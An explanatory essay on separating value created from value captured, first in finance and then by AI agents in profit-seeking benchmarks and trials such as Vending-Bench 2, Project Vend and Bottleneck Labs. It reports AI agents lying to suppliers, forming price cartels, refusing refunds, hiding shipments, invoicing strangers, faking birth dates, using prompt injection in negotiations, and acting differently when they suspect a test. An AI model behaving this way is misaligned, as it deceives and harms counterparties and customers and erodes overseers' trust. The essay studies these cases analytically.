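Cochrane (2013), in *Finance*, disputed the whole approach and suggested that the crisis showed too little active trading rather than too much. Cochrane argued that no economist knows the right size for an industry, and that it is more useful to look for specific failures, such as bank runs. If people bought more financial services and the price didn't fall, the simplest explanation is that they wanted more of them. Percentage fees on ordinary funds did fall, with the average for actively managed share funds dropping from 2.19% in 1980 to 1% in 2007. Tan's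 summary reports that such fees rose, but the difference may come from how one-off sales charges were counted.

Cochrane adds that some of the measured growth replaced work people used to do for themselves. Someone who stops picking their own shares and pays a fund to do it raises GDP, just as someone who hires a cleaner does. The growth in GDP then overstates how much new service is being produced, but the customer may still be much better off.

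Cochrane accepted that the most expensive funds are hard to explain. Hedge funds typically charge around 2% of assets a year plus about a fifth of any profits. Share funds as a group earn almost exactly the market return before fees, and studies have found no reliable way to pick the better managers in advance. Cochrane cites an estimate that active management costs 0.67% a year, or $670 on $100,000. Conversable Economist (2013), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Cochrane's essay, highlights the reply that if investors have kept paying such fees through decades of criticism, perhaps the critics are wrong. That is a fair warning, but persistent demand shows only that customers expect to benefit, not that they do. People also kept trading on Polymarket while most of the profits went to a small group of other users.

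Luigi Zingales took the opposite side in a 2015 address to the American Finance Association, arguing that neither theory nor evidence supports the belief that all of finance's growth benefited society. He pointed to the $139 billion in fines that financial firms paid to US authorities between 2012 and 2014. The fines are evidence of widespread misconduct, but they don't measure how much of the industry's income came from it.

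There is also some evidence that the growth of finance harms other industries. Cecchetti and Kharroubi (2013) found in *Why does financial sector growth crowd out real economic growth?* that productivity tends to grow more slowly where finance grows faster. They suggest that finance hires skilled people whom other firms need, and that extra lending goes disproportionately to projects with plenty of collateral, such as buildings, even though these projects tend to be less productive. The pattern could also have other causes. For example, lenders might turn to property because productive companies have few new projects to fund.

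In *The Value of Everything* (2018), Mariana Mazzucato argues that the line between productive and unproductive activity has always been a choice, and that the convention of counting banks' margins as output made finance look productive. She wants economists to redraw the line so that income from extracting value no longer counts as value created.

The history of FISIM supports the first part of this argument, since a change in the rules did reclassify the same interest payments from a transfer to a service. Redrawing the line between the two is harder. Burgess points out that if statisticians ignored margins, GDP would leave out the services that banks provide in return for them. A single interest payment can include payment for useful checking, compensation for risk and profit from a customer's inertia, so it would be wrong to classify the whole industry as either a service or a transfer.

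### Separating an AI agent's service from its income

An AI agent that manages $100,000 of savings for 1% a year earns $1,000. If the market doubles, the agent earns $2,000 for the same work. Its owner could check whether it provides any service by comparing the customer's return after fees with that of a low-fee index fund of similar risk, over a period that includes a bad year. If the agent sells insurance against rare events, even several good years may be weak evidence that it does.

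A lending agent's output should be measured like a bank's, by comparing the interest it charges with the interest on equally risky loans. Suppose it lends $1,000 for a year at 20%, and equally risky loans are available elsewhere at 17%. It earns $200 in interest, but its service to the borrowers is worth at most $30, and some of that $30 may come from borrowers who didn't shop around.

The service is easier to observe for agent A, which repairs software. Someone can count the faults it fixed and check a month later whether they came back. But that count would be just as high for agent B, which took its client from an equally good rival.

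## What do AI agents do when told to make money?

Several companies have given AI agents money and a way to trade, told them to earn more, and kept the agents' emails and much of their reasoning. Unlike a bank's accounts, these records often show how an agent made its money. Most of the agents tried to sell ordinary things, though some also lied, sent spam or billed strangers.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

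In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The model pays a daily fee of $2 for the machine and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

Some suppliers try to cheat by quoting absurd prices or switching the goods after agreeing a deal. Others go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

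Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several models operate machines at the same location. The models may trade or cooperate, but each is scored separately. The balances below are averages from the solo test, and the examples of conduct come from both versions.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
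| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made up competing quotes, joined price cartels, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

Astra and Sol finished within 7% of each other, so their balances don't show how differently they behaved. The balances also exclude computing costs, which according to Andon Labs were about $810 for a year with Astra and $104 with Sol. After subtracting those costs and the initial $500, Astra gained $14,205 and Sol $13,824, which reduces the lead of Astra, the honest model, from $1,087 to $381.

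Worse conduct wasn't associated with higher scores. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than Sol or Opus 5.5 and ended the year with about $5,000 less than Astra. But the models differ in skill as well as honesty, so comparing them doesn't show how much any of them gained by lying. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without the lies.

The averages are also rough, because each comes from only five or six runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, which is more than the gap between its average and Opus 5.5's.

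### Lies to suppliers

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused. The second supplier matched the invented price. If Opus 5.5 then bought 2,000 sodas at that price, it saved $700.

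At most, all $700 is a transfer from the supplier. The second supplier presumably made some money at $1.00, or it would have turned the order down, so the sale probably created value and the lie only changed how the two sides divided it. If that supplier would have charged an honest buyer $1.20, the lie was worth 20 cents per soda, and the other 15 cents came from shopping around. Shopping around creates value if the new supplier has lower costs, but if both suppliers have the same costs, it only shifts profit from suppliers to the buyer.

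In another run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had actually paid, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices for months. Opus 5.5 had used that distributor for about three weeks.

Such lies can also harm buyers who tell the truth. Suppliers who see enough invented quotes will stop believing real ones, so an honest buyer can no longer use a better offer to get a discount. Skilled freelancers suffered a similar loss when AI made it easy to write good job proposals.

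Sol's profit from keeping goods that a supplier forgot to bill for is more clearly value taken from others. The supplier loses whatever the goods cost it, and loses more if it spends time looking for the mistake. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. Sol's sale of stock it had promised to withdraw is less clear. If the stock was good, customers got what they paid for, but if it was spoiled, they may have lost more than Sol gained.

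The best scores didn't depend on any of this. Andon Labs attributes them to working steadily through the whole year and finding good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by looking for better suppliers, none of which requires dishonesty.

### Cartels, truces and refunds

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model recognised at one point that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. It later made similar proposals anyway, asking rivals to divide up products or set minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, while OpenAI's model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one.

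A working cartel has the same effects as a monopoly, and breaking the cartel reverses them. Suppose two agents sell cans that cost them $1 each and agree to charge $3. Customers buy 40 cans a day, 20 from each agent. Then one agent cuts its price to $2.50, and customers buy 50 cans a day, all from that agent. Its daily profit rises from $40 to $75, its rival's falls from $40 to nothing, and customers gain about $22.50. Total surplus therefore rises by about $17.50 a day. If Opus 5's truces were agreements on price, customers were probably better off when it broke them.

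Opus 5.5, released later, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Refusing to collude can't explain its lower balance in the solo test, because a model running alone has nobody to collude with. In four Arena games between Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, none colluded. Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, about 27% less than it made alone.

Customers may have benefited from that drop in profit, since rival machines usually bring lower prices and more choice. Andon Labs scores only the sellers, so nobody knows how much the simulated customers gained, or how much real ones would have.

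Refunds affected the scores much less. Over six games, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a game, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing, since there was no clear penalty. Refusing a refund that is owed transfers money from the customer to the agent and wastes the time the customer spent asking. Refusing one that isn't owed prevents a transfer, so the totals alone don't show how much of the $655 GPT-5.6 Sol should have paid.

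Models could have earned much more by running the machine well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly four times Astra's balance.

### What if the model knows it is a test?

Part of the misconduct may come from the instruction, which makes profit the main goal and the final balance the only measure of success. Opus 5 and its rivals also faced little restraint. They could report problems to the company's management by email, but they always got the same automatic reply, and nobody ever stepped in. TechRepublic mentions a separate benchmark on whether AI managers coerce the agents under them. In that benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. An instruction not to lie to suppliers might likewise have changed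 the results above.

Other tests reward taking money outright, such as security tests that score models by how much they could take from vulnerable contracts. All of these models were only asked to get money, and a model trained to make a profit may behave differently.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the published paper on it. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable assumed it was a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. It ranked 12th. Its suspicions were partly right, because the benchmark does include suppliers who cheat.

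Fable's case suggests that a model can score lower when it suspects it is being tested, but this suspicion could make it more or less honest. It may lie more freely if it thinks no real person will suffer, or it may behave better because it thinks someone is watching. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson gave this uncertainty as a reason for moving to businesses with real customers, according to a summary of his talk by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026).

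Anthropic audited its Mythos 5.2 model and found that in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

### A real shop that gave too much away

Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's Project Vend, sold to real customers who were Anthropic's own staff and enjoyed tricking it. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sometimes quoted prices without checking what the goods cost. According to Anthropic, selling metal cubes below cost caused the sharpest fall in the shop's value.

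A seller's loss can be as misleading a measure of value as a profit. Suppose Claudius buys a tungsten cube for $80 and sells it for $50 to someone who would have paid up to $60. The shop loses $30 and the customer gains $10, so total surplus falls by only $20. If Claudius gives away a bag of chips that cost $1 to someone who would have paid $1.50, the shop loses $1 but total surplus rises by 50 cents.

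In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including one that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting, and considered this one of the most useful changes. Claudius then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic. Part of the extra profit therefore came from customers who had been paying too little. The rest presumably came from selling more and from no longer buying items that nobody wanted even at cost.

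Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's troubles arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. The models in Vending-Bench 2 erred in the other direction, but they were also newer, had a harsher instruction and dealt with simulated people, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

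One deal that Claudius and Cash nearly made would have earned or lost money without any sale. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a fixed price. Cash offered 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, and suggested that the two sides exchange only the difference between that price and the actual price in January. At 80 cents a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $60, and at 50 cents, the engineer would have owed the shop $60. Such a contract only moves money from one side to the other, unless one of them needs protection against changes in the price of onions. It would also have been illegal, because a US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures, and Cash cancelled it when a colleague pointed this out.

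People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. If the shop's profit leaves out the cost of their time, the shop may have created less value than its accounts suggest, or none.

### Fake customers and unwanted invoices

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents much more freedom. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul was given 24 hours, $350 and an iPhone app with 61 users, and told to grow the business as much as possible. Saul found that it couldn't post on Reddit and struggled to buy advertising from Apple or Meta. With time running out, it set up a $99.50 campaign on a service that recruits people to test apps, and arranged an incentive for the testers to buy the app.

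Any sales from that campaign would have returned the business's own money, minus fees. The app would have gained paying customers who didn't necessarily want it, and the testers would have spent time on it. Saul gained five users and no revenue. It also changed the app's price six times in 12 hours and ended up giving the app away.

In the later trial, where the agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices to strangers, seven agents had $300 each and 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs found that the agent running on Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale. After the Grok agent reached its email limit, it sent $81 worth of invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emailed them on its behalf. The two agents' invoices totaled $12,431.

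All of these invoices were attempts to take money from others, and they would have been profitable even if very few recipients had paid. Qwen's invoices averaged $247, so a mistaken payment from just one of the 50 recipients would have given it the highest revenue of the seven agents. None of the agents had a customer, and the only money any of them received was $5 that the Grok agent paid itself.

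Much of the burden of the 2,797 emails fell on other people, and the agents' own spending was mostly wasted too. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, plus around $2,800 of computing, and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Sleeping was probably a better use of their time than more of the same work, and almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the three days, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

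One tactic did create something of value. Qwen offered free audits of public software projects, and a developer agreed to recommend the service on social media in return for one. The developer wrote that the audit was useful. This is weak evidence of quality because the recommendation was given in exchange for the audit, though a developer who found it useless could easily have said nothing. Unlike the strangers who were sent invoices, the developer chose the exchange, but it didn't add to Qwen's bank balance.

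Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen and Grok when it learned what they were doing, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have collected.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

In MMM-Bench, Andon Labs had three models each start five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours. Each had a bank account, a website, email and a way to take payments. Under the rules Faisal lists, agents couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, refunds had to be easy, and products had to arrive within 24 hours and be something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

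| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent just $65 on advertising for each business. It wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing customers. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs added that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. These results justified the pessimism, since an agent that had left its $1,000 in the bank would have done better than all fifteen businesses.

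Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Builders paid it $316 for reports showing that their plans met energy rules, and bereaved families or friends paid $338 for funeral programmes printed or designed the same day. Andon Labs lists two sales and a $503 loss for the funeral business, which means the business spent about $841.

Those customers may have valued what they bought at far more than the average price of $169, since someone who needs a funeral programme by tomorrow has few other options. But Fable's five businesses together lost $1,013. If all their spending used up real resources, total surplus rose only if the 11 buyers valued their purchases at an average of over $92 more than they paid, before counting the cost of computing.

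The true threshold could be lower, because much of the money went to Google for advertising, which is income for Google. But the ads also took spots from other sellers, who lost the chance to reach those customers. Google sells advertising by auction, so the price roughly reflects what another seller would have paid. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, so another seller would probably have made better use of many of those clicks.

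All twelve sales came through Google, and there were no reports of invoices sent to strangers or of mass emails. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Using a false date to pass a check the agent should have failed creates no value and can harm whoever relies on the check. A promise is harder to judge, because the customer loses only if the seller can't keep it.

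Comparing the two trials can't show whether the ban on contacting strangers kept these agents honest. Bottleneck Labs had no such ban and its agents sent spam, but the trials differed in much more than their rules. The MMM-Bench models were newer, and neither Qwen nor Grok, which sent all of the invoices in the earlier trial, took part. Andon Labs gave each business more than three times as much money and built a platform on which agents could open shops and advertise. Bottleneck Labs' agents got only 76 paid views of their advertising in total, so they had fewer honest ways to find a buyer. Testing the rule would require running the same models on the same platform with and without the ban.

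Three days is also a short time in which to judge a business, especially one that opens in the weeks before Christmas. Most new shops would look like failures after 77 hours, and a business that depends on repeat customers would barely have had time to get any. A seller who cheats wouldn't yet have lost anyone's trust, so the results don't show how bad conduct would hurt the business later.

### Work that clients accept

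An agent that does jobs people already pay for doesn't need to invent a business or find a market. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for a total of more than $140,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best agent at the time, did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. That result is more than a year old, so it's a poor guide to what current agents can do.

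Software was easier even then. In February 2025, OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 freelance programming tasks for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The best model completed tasks worth about $400,000. Most tasks had automated tests, so a model's work counted only if the software did what the client had asked.

A price a client agreed to pay is some evidence of value, because people rarely pay more for a job than they expect it to be worth to them. The fake invoices and invented price quotes provide no such evidence. The evidence is stronger when the client can check the work before paying, or can easily get a refund, as MMM-Bench's customers could. In both freelance benchmarks, though, the client paid a person, and the agent's "earnings" are the price of a job that someone else had already done.

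How much value an agent adds depends partly on what the worker it replaces can do instead. Suppose a client pays $200 for an animation that takes a freelancer a day, and the freelancer could earn $150 that day doing something else. An agent makes an equally good animation for $20 of computing and charges the same $200. The agent's profit is $180 and the freelancer is $50 worse off, so total surplus rises by $130. If the freelancer finds no other work and values the free day at only $30, the sale and the agent's profit are the same, but the freelancer is $170 worse off and total surplus rises by just $10.

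Agents could add much more value by doing jobs that nobody does now because a person would charge too much. If the client would pay at most $100 for the animation, freelancers with better offers will turn it down. An agent that could make it for $20 would create $80 of value without taking work from anyone. Benchmarks built from completed freelance projects leave out such jobs because they include only projects that were worth a person's fee.

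## How can the created and captured parts of a gain be measured?

The agent that made the animation may have raised total surplus by $130 or by only $10, depending on facts about the freelancer that aren't in the agent's records. Researchers have several ways to find this out, from comparing prices and numbers of deals to running experiments on whole markets.

### Better prices and extra deals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees traded their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then haggled on the company's messaging platform without human help. Each person had $100 to spend, and people handed over the goods they sold. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

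Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once and told nobody which one was real. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing the same items across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that a seller with Opus got $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer bought a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was.

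If the bike would have changed hands either way, the extra $27 is a transfer from buyer to seller, and the average differences of $2.68 and $2.45 are also transfers. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel out, so everyone would be paying for a better model while prices rose by only about 23 cents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a similar price effect in simulated retail, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more.

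Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. An extra deal usually creates value, because the buyer wants the item more than the seller does. But Haiku users might otherwise have made the deals that Opus users gained. Suppose a market is split evenly between Opus users, who average six deals each, and Haiku users, who average four. If everyone would have averaged four deals using Haiku, Opus added deals to the market. If everyone would have averaged five, Opus users gained one deal each on average and Haiku users lost one, so the total number of deals stayed the same.

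An extra deal for one user can even lower total surplus. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a snowboard, one buyer would pay up to $70, and another would pay up to $60. If the second buyer's quicker agent gets the snowboard, the deal creates $20 of surplus instead of $30. A completed deal also doesn't guarantee much value. In the real market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

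The users hardly noticed the difference between the models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing money. The answers could also mean that Opus's extra deals weren't worth much to its users, though 28 people are too few to tell.

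Comparing whole markets would help to show whether Opus's extra deals were new. If they were, an all-Opus market should produce a larger total gain than a mixed one. Anthropic compared people and items but not the total gains of the four markets. The number of deals is a rough substitute. The two all-Opus markets produced 418 deals and the two mixed markets 364, a difference of 27 per market. But the two all-Opus markets differed from each other by 46 deals (186 and 232), so the difference of 27 could easily be chance.

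Even a reliable count of deals wouldn't show how much they were worth. The interviews asked sellers for the lowest price they would accept and buyers what they would pay. Adding up the difference between these prices for every deal would give a better estimate of each market's total gain, if people answered honestly and knew their own limits.

### Scoring both sides of a deal

In a negotiation experiment, researchers can decide in advance what each outcome is worth to each side. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating two things besides the rent. Having the tenant move in a month early is worth $300 to the landlord and costs the tenant $100. Permission to keep a dog is worth $400 to the tenant and costs the landlord $150. If they agree to both, the landlord gains $150 and the tenant gains $300, so the deal creates $450 of value. If the tenant also agrees to pay $100 more in rent,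 the landlord gains $250 and the tenant gains $200, but the total is still $450. Negotiation researchers call the total "value created" and each side's share "value claimed".

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large competition, run from MIT, that scored created and captured value separately. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model. Each agent negotiated with every other one over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The figures below come from the paper's first version, which covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published later covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

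Vaccaro and colleagues used another model to rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. In the tenancy and job negotiations, agents whose instructions were rated 50 points warmer created about 270 more points of value for the two sides combined and got about 130 more for themselves, because they reached agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth made no detectable difference to the value created, and agents whose instructions were rated 50 points warmer got about 30 fewer points for themselves.

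Dominance, by contrast, seemed to help the agent at the other side's expense. Among completed deals, 50 more points of dominance went with about 21 more points for the agent but about 6 fewer for the two sides together, which suggests that the other side lost slightly more than the agent gained. These losses are tiny compared with what the two sides lose when they fail to reach a deal. The combined value of completed deals was about 4,300 points and typically varied by only about 2%, but 31% of the tenancy and job negotiations ended without a deal.

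These are all averages over very noisy results, and warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in value created. People who write warm instructions may also write better ones in other ways.

The individual agents show more clearly why the two scores need to be separate. The agent that claimed the most value did so through prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. A ranking by each agent's own gains would have put it first, although only about 4% of agents left a worse impression on the other side. The overall winner planned carefully before making any offers, and did better than 99% of agents at creating value and 93% at claiming it.

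*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and custom-built statistical agents in bargaining games. The statistical agents extracted the most surplus, but other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. Looking only at those agents' earnings would miss any worthwhile deals that fell through.

A joint score is also incomplete, because it covers only the people who negotiate. Two sellers who agree to fix prices would get an excellent joint score, since the customers who pay the higher prices aren't part of the negotiation. The score can overstate the loss when talks fail, because a real tenant who walks away can rent another flat and the landlord can find another tenant. Outside an experiment, each side also has good reason to hide what a deal is worth to it.

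### A simulated market with a known best outcome

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which the researchers know what every purchase is worth to the customer. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers look for meals among 300 restaurants, which have agents of their own. Each customer wants certain dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase is

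gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. If those dishes cost $20 on average, the right meal is worth $40, and a customer who gets it for $17 gains $23. A customer who pays $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $15. The two restaurants take in almost the same amount of money.

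Consumer welfare is the sum of all the customers' gains. Bansal and colleagues compared it with the highest level possible in that market. When the search tool gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, especially with longer lists of results. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut consumer welfare by about 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are old, and current ones may search much better.

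Consumer welfare leaves out restaurants' gains and losses, so it rises both when better matches create value and when lower prices only move money from restaurants to customers.

Two of the simple strategies that Bansal and colleagues used for comparison can help separate created value from captured value. One picks at random among the restaurants that meet all the customer's requirements. Every meal it buys is suitable, so it falls short of the maximum only because it pays higher prices. That shortfall is a transfer to the restaurants, unless the cheaper restaurants also have lower costs. The other strategy picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities. It falls short because some customers pay for meals that are worth nothing to them, which is a real loss.

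The simulation also showed ways for a restaurant to earn more without offering anything better. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A restaurant could therefore win orders by answering faster than its rivals, which would give every restaurant a reason to spend money on speed, as trading firms do. Restaurants could also put fake awards or hidden commands in their descriptions. These had little effect on the best models, but the hidden commands often diverted all the payments made by weaker models such as GPT-4o.

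### What the last dollar of profit adds

In a real market, nobody knows what each purchase is worth to everyone involved, but economists can sometimes infer it from things they can observe. Kurlat (2019), in *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, did this for people who make money by telling good investments from bad ones. Kurlat's ratio, r, is the social value of a little more expertise divided by its value to the firm that acquires it. If r is 1, an extra dollar earned through expertise adds a dollar to total surplus. If r is 0, the whole dollar comes from other people. (For business research, the equivalent ratio was at least two.)

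Suppose AI agents buy used laptops to resell. A good laptop is worth $100 to them and a faulty one is worth nothing, but only the owners know which is which. The agents pay $80 for any laptop that looks sound, and some owners of good laptops won't sell at that price. One agent then gets better at spotting faults, so it turns down a faulty laptop and buys a good one instead. That leaves it $100 better off, and the owner of the faulty laptop misses out on $80. If the good laptop came from an owner who had only just become willing to sell at $80, that owner is no better off, and total surplus rises by $20. If another agent would have bought the good laptop anyway, total surplus doesn't rise.

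If half of the extra good laptops would otherwise have stayed with their owners, total surplus rises by an average of $10 for every $100 the agent gains, so r is 0.10. Kurlat's formula gives the same answer without anyone having to ask the owners:

r = η × (1 − (1 − f) / α)

Here f is the share of purchases that turn out to be bad, α is the value buyers get for each dollar they spend, and η is the percentage by which trade in good assets grows when buyers have 1% more money to spend. If 12% of the laptops are faulty, $80 buys an average of $88 worth of laptop, so α is 1.10. Dividing the share of good laptops, 0.88, by α gives 0.8, so good laptops sell for 80% of what they are worth to the buyer. Each additional sale of a good laptop therefore creates value equal to the other 20%, and with an η of 0.5, r is 0.10.

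Kurlat applied the formula to junk bonds, which are issued by companies with a high risk of default. Investment banks underwrite these bonds, meaning they assess the companies and sell their bonds to investors. Kurlat took f from default rates and α from studies of underwriting fees, and estimated η from how the market changed around the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert. In the 2019 article, Kurlat estimated r at 0.16, so about 16 cents of the last dollar that underwriters earned was new value and the other 84 cents came from other people.

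A working paper, Kurlat (2016), gave a range of 0.09 to 0.26 for junk bonds and 0.64 to 0.83 for venture capital. A later version, Kurlat (2017), put venture capital at 0.73. By these estimates, choosing which start-ups to fund creates much more value per dollar of profit than underwriting junk bonds does. The true figure for venture capital could be higher, because the model doesn't count benefits to outsiders, such as companies that learn from a start-up's inventions. The junk bond estimate depends heavily on one bank's collapse, which happened while other things were also changing.

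The ratio also applies only at the margin. If nobody could tell good bonds from bad, the market might not exist, so the first experts could have created a lot of value even if the latest ones mostly take business from each other. A ratio of 0.16 suggests that a slightly smaller underwriting industry would be better for society, but it can't justify abolishing it.

The same approach could work for agents that buy used goods, screen borrowers or choose investments. Failure rates and profits should be easy to find. Estimating η is harder because it requires an event that changes how much money the buyers have. For example, if a resale website suspended half of its buying agents for a month, researchers could see how many of the good laptops still sold.

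### Treating some markets more than others

A more direct method is to give agents to a larger share of people in some markets than in others. Economists have already used the same design to study help for job-seekers, where one person can easily get a job at another's expense.

Suppose 50 of the 100 job-seekers in a town get help with their search. Thirty of them find work, compared with 20 of the 50 who get no help. Researchers running an ordinary trial would conclude that the help raised people's chances of finding work from 40% to 60%. But if 50 out of 100 job-seekers also find work in similar towns where nobody gets help, the help created no jobs and gave five people jobs that five others would have had.

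Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested for this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, a study of young, educated job-seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job-seekers to be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They also chose at random which people in each market would get the offer. After eight months, people who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who hadn't. However, the advantage faded, and part of it had come at the expense of job-seekers who weren't offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme seemed to have very little net benefit.

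A company could test a shopping agent the same way. Suppose it chooses 90 towns, each with its own market for used goods. It offers the agent to nobody in 30 towns, to half the residents in another 30, and to everyone in the rest. Researchers then estimate how much each person gained from trading, before subtracting the cost of running the agent.

| Share of residents with the agent | Average gain with it | Average gain without it | Average gain for everyone |
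|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $40 | $40 |
| Half | $52 | $32 | $42 |
| All | $43 | – | $43 |

In the towns where half the residents have the agent, users gain $20 more than their neighbours. A researcher who ran a trial in just one of those towns would count all $20 as the agent's benefit. But compared with residents of the towns without any agents, users gain only $12 more, and their neighbours gain $8 less. When everyone has the agent, the average gain is just $3 higher than when nobody does.

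If the agent costs $5 per person to run, giving it to everyone lowers total surplus by $2 per person. People would still want it, because in a town where half the residents have it, a resident gains $52 with the agent and $32 without it.

If the average gain had risen to $60 in the towns where everyone has the agent, the agent would have been creating a lot of value, and the neighbours' losses in the other towns would have mattered less. An ordinary trial can't distinguish these two situations because it could find the same $20 difference in both.

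The method's main drawback is that it needs many separate markets, because each town counts as only one observation, even if it has thousands of users. Project Deal had just four markets, and none in which everybody used Haiku. Online markets are also hard to keep separate, because an agent in one town can buy goods listed in another. A company could instead vary the share of agent users by type of product, so that, for example, half the bicycle buyers have an agent but none of the furniture buyers do. However, people who save money on a bicycle may spend it on a sofa, so one market could still affect the other.

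### Four questions about one agent

These methods all help establish who paid an agent, what the payers would have done otherwise, who else lost, and how much everyone spent competing. A ticket reseller is a good test case because people disagree about whether resellers are useful.

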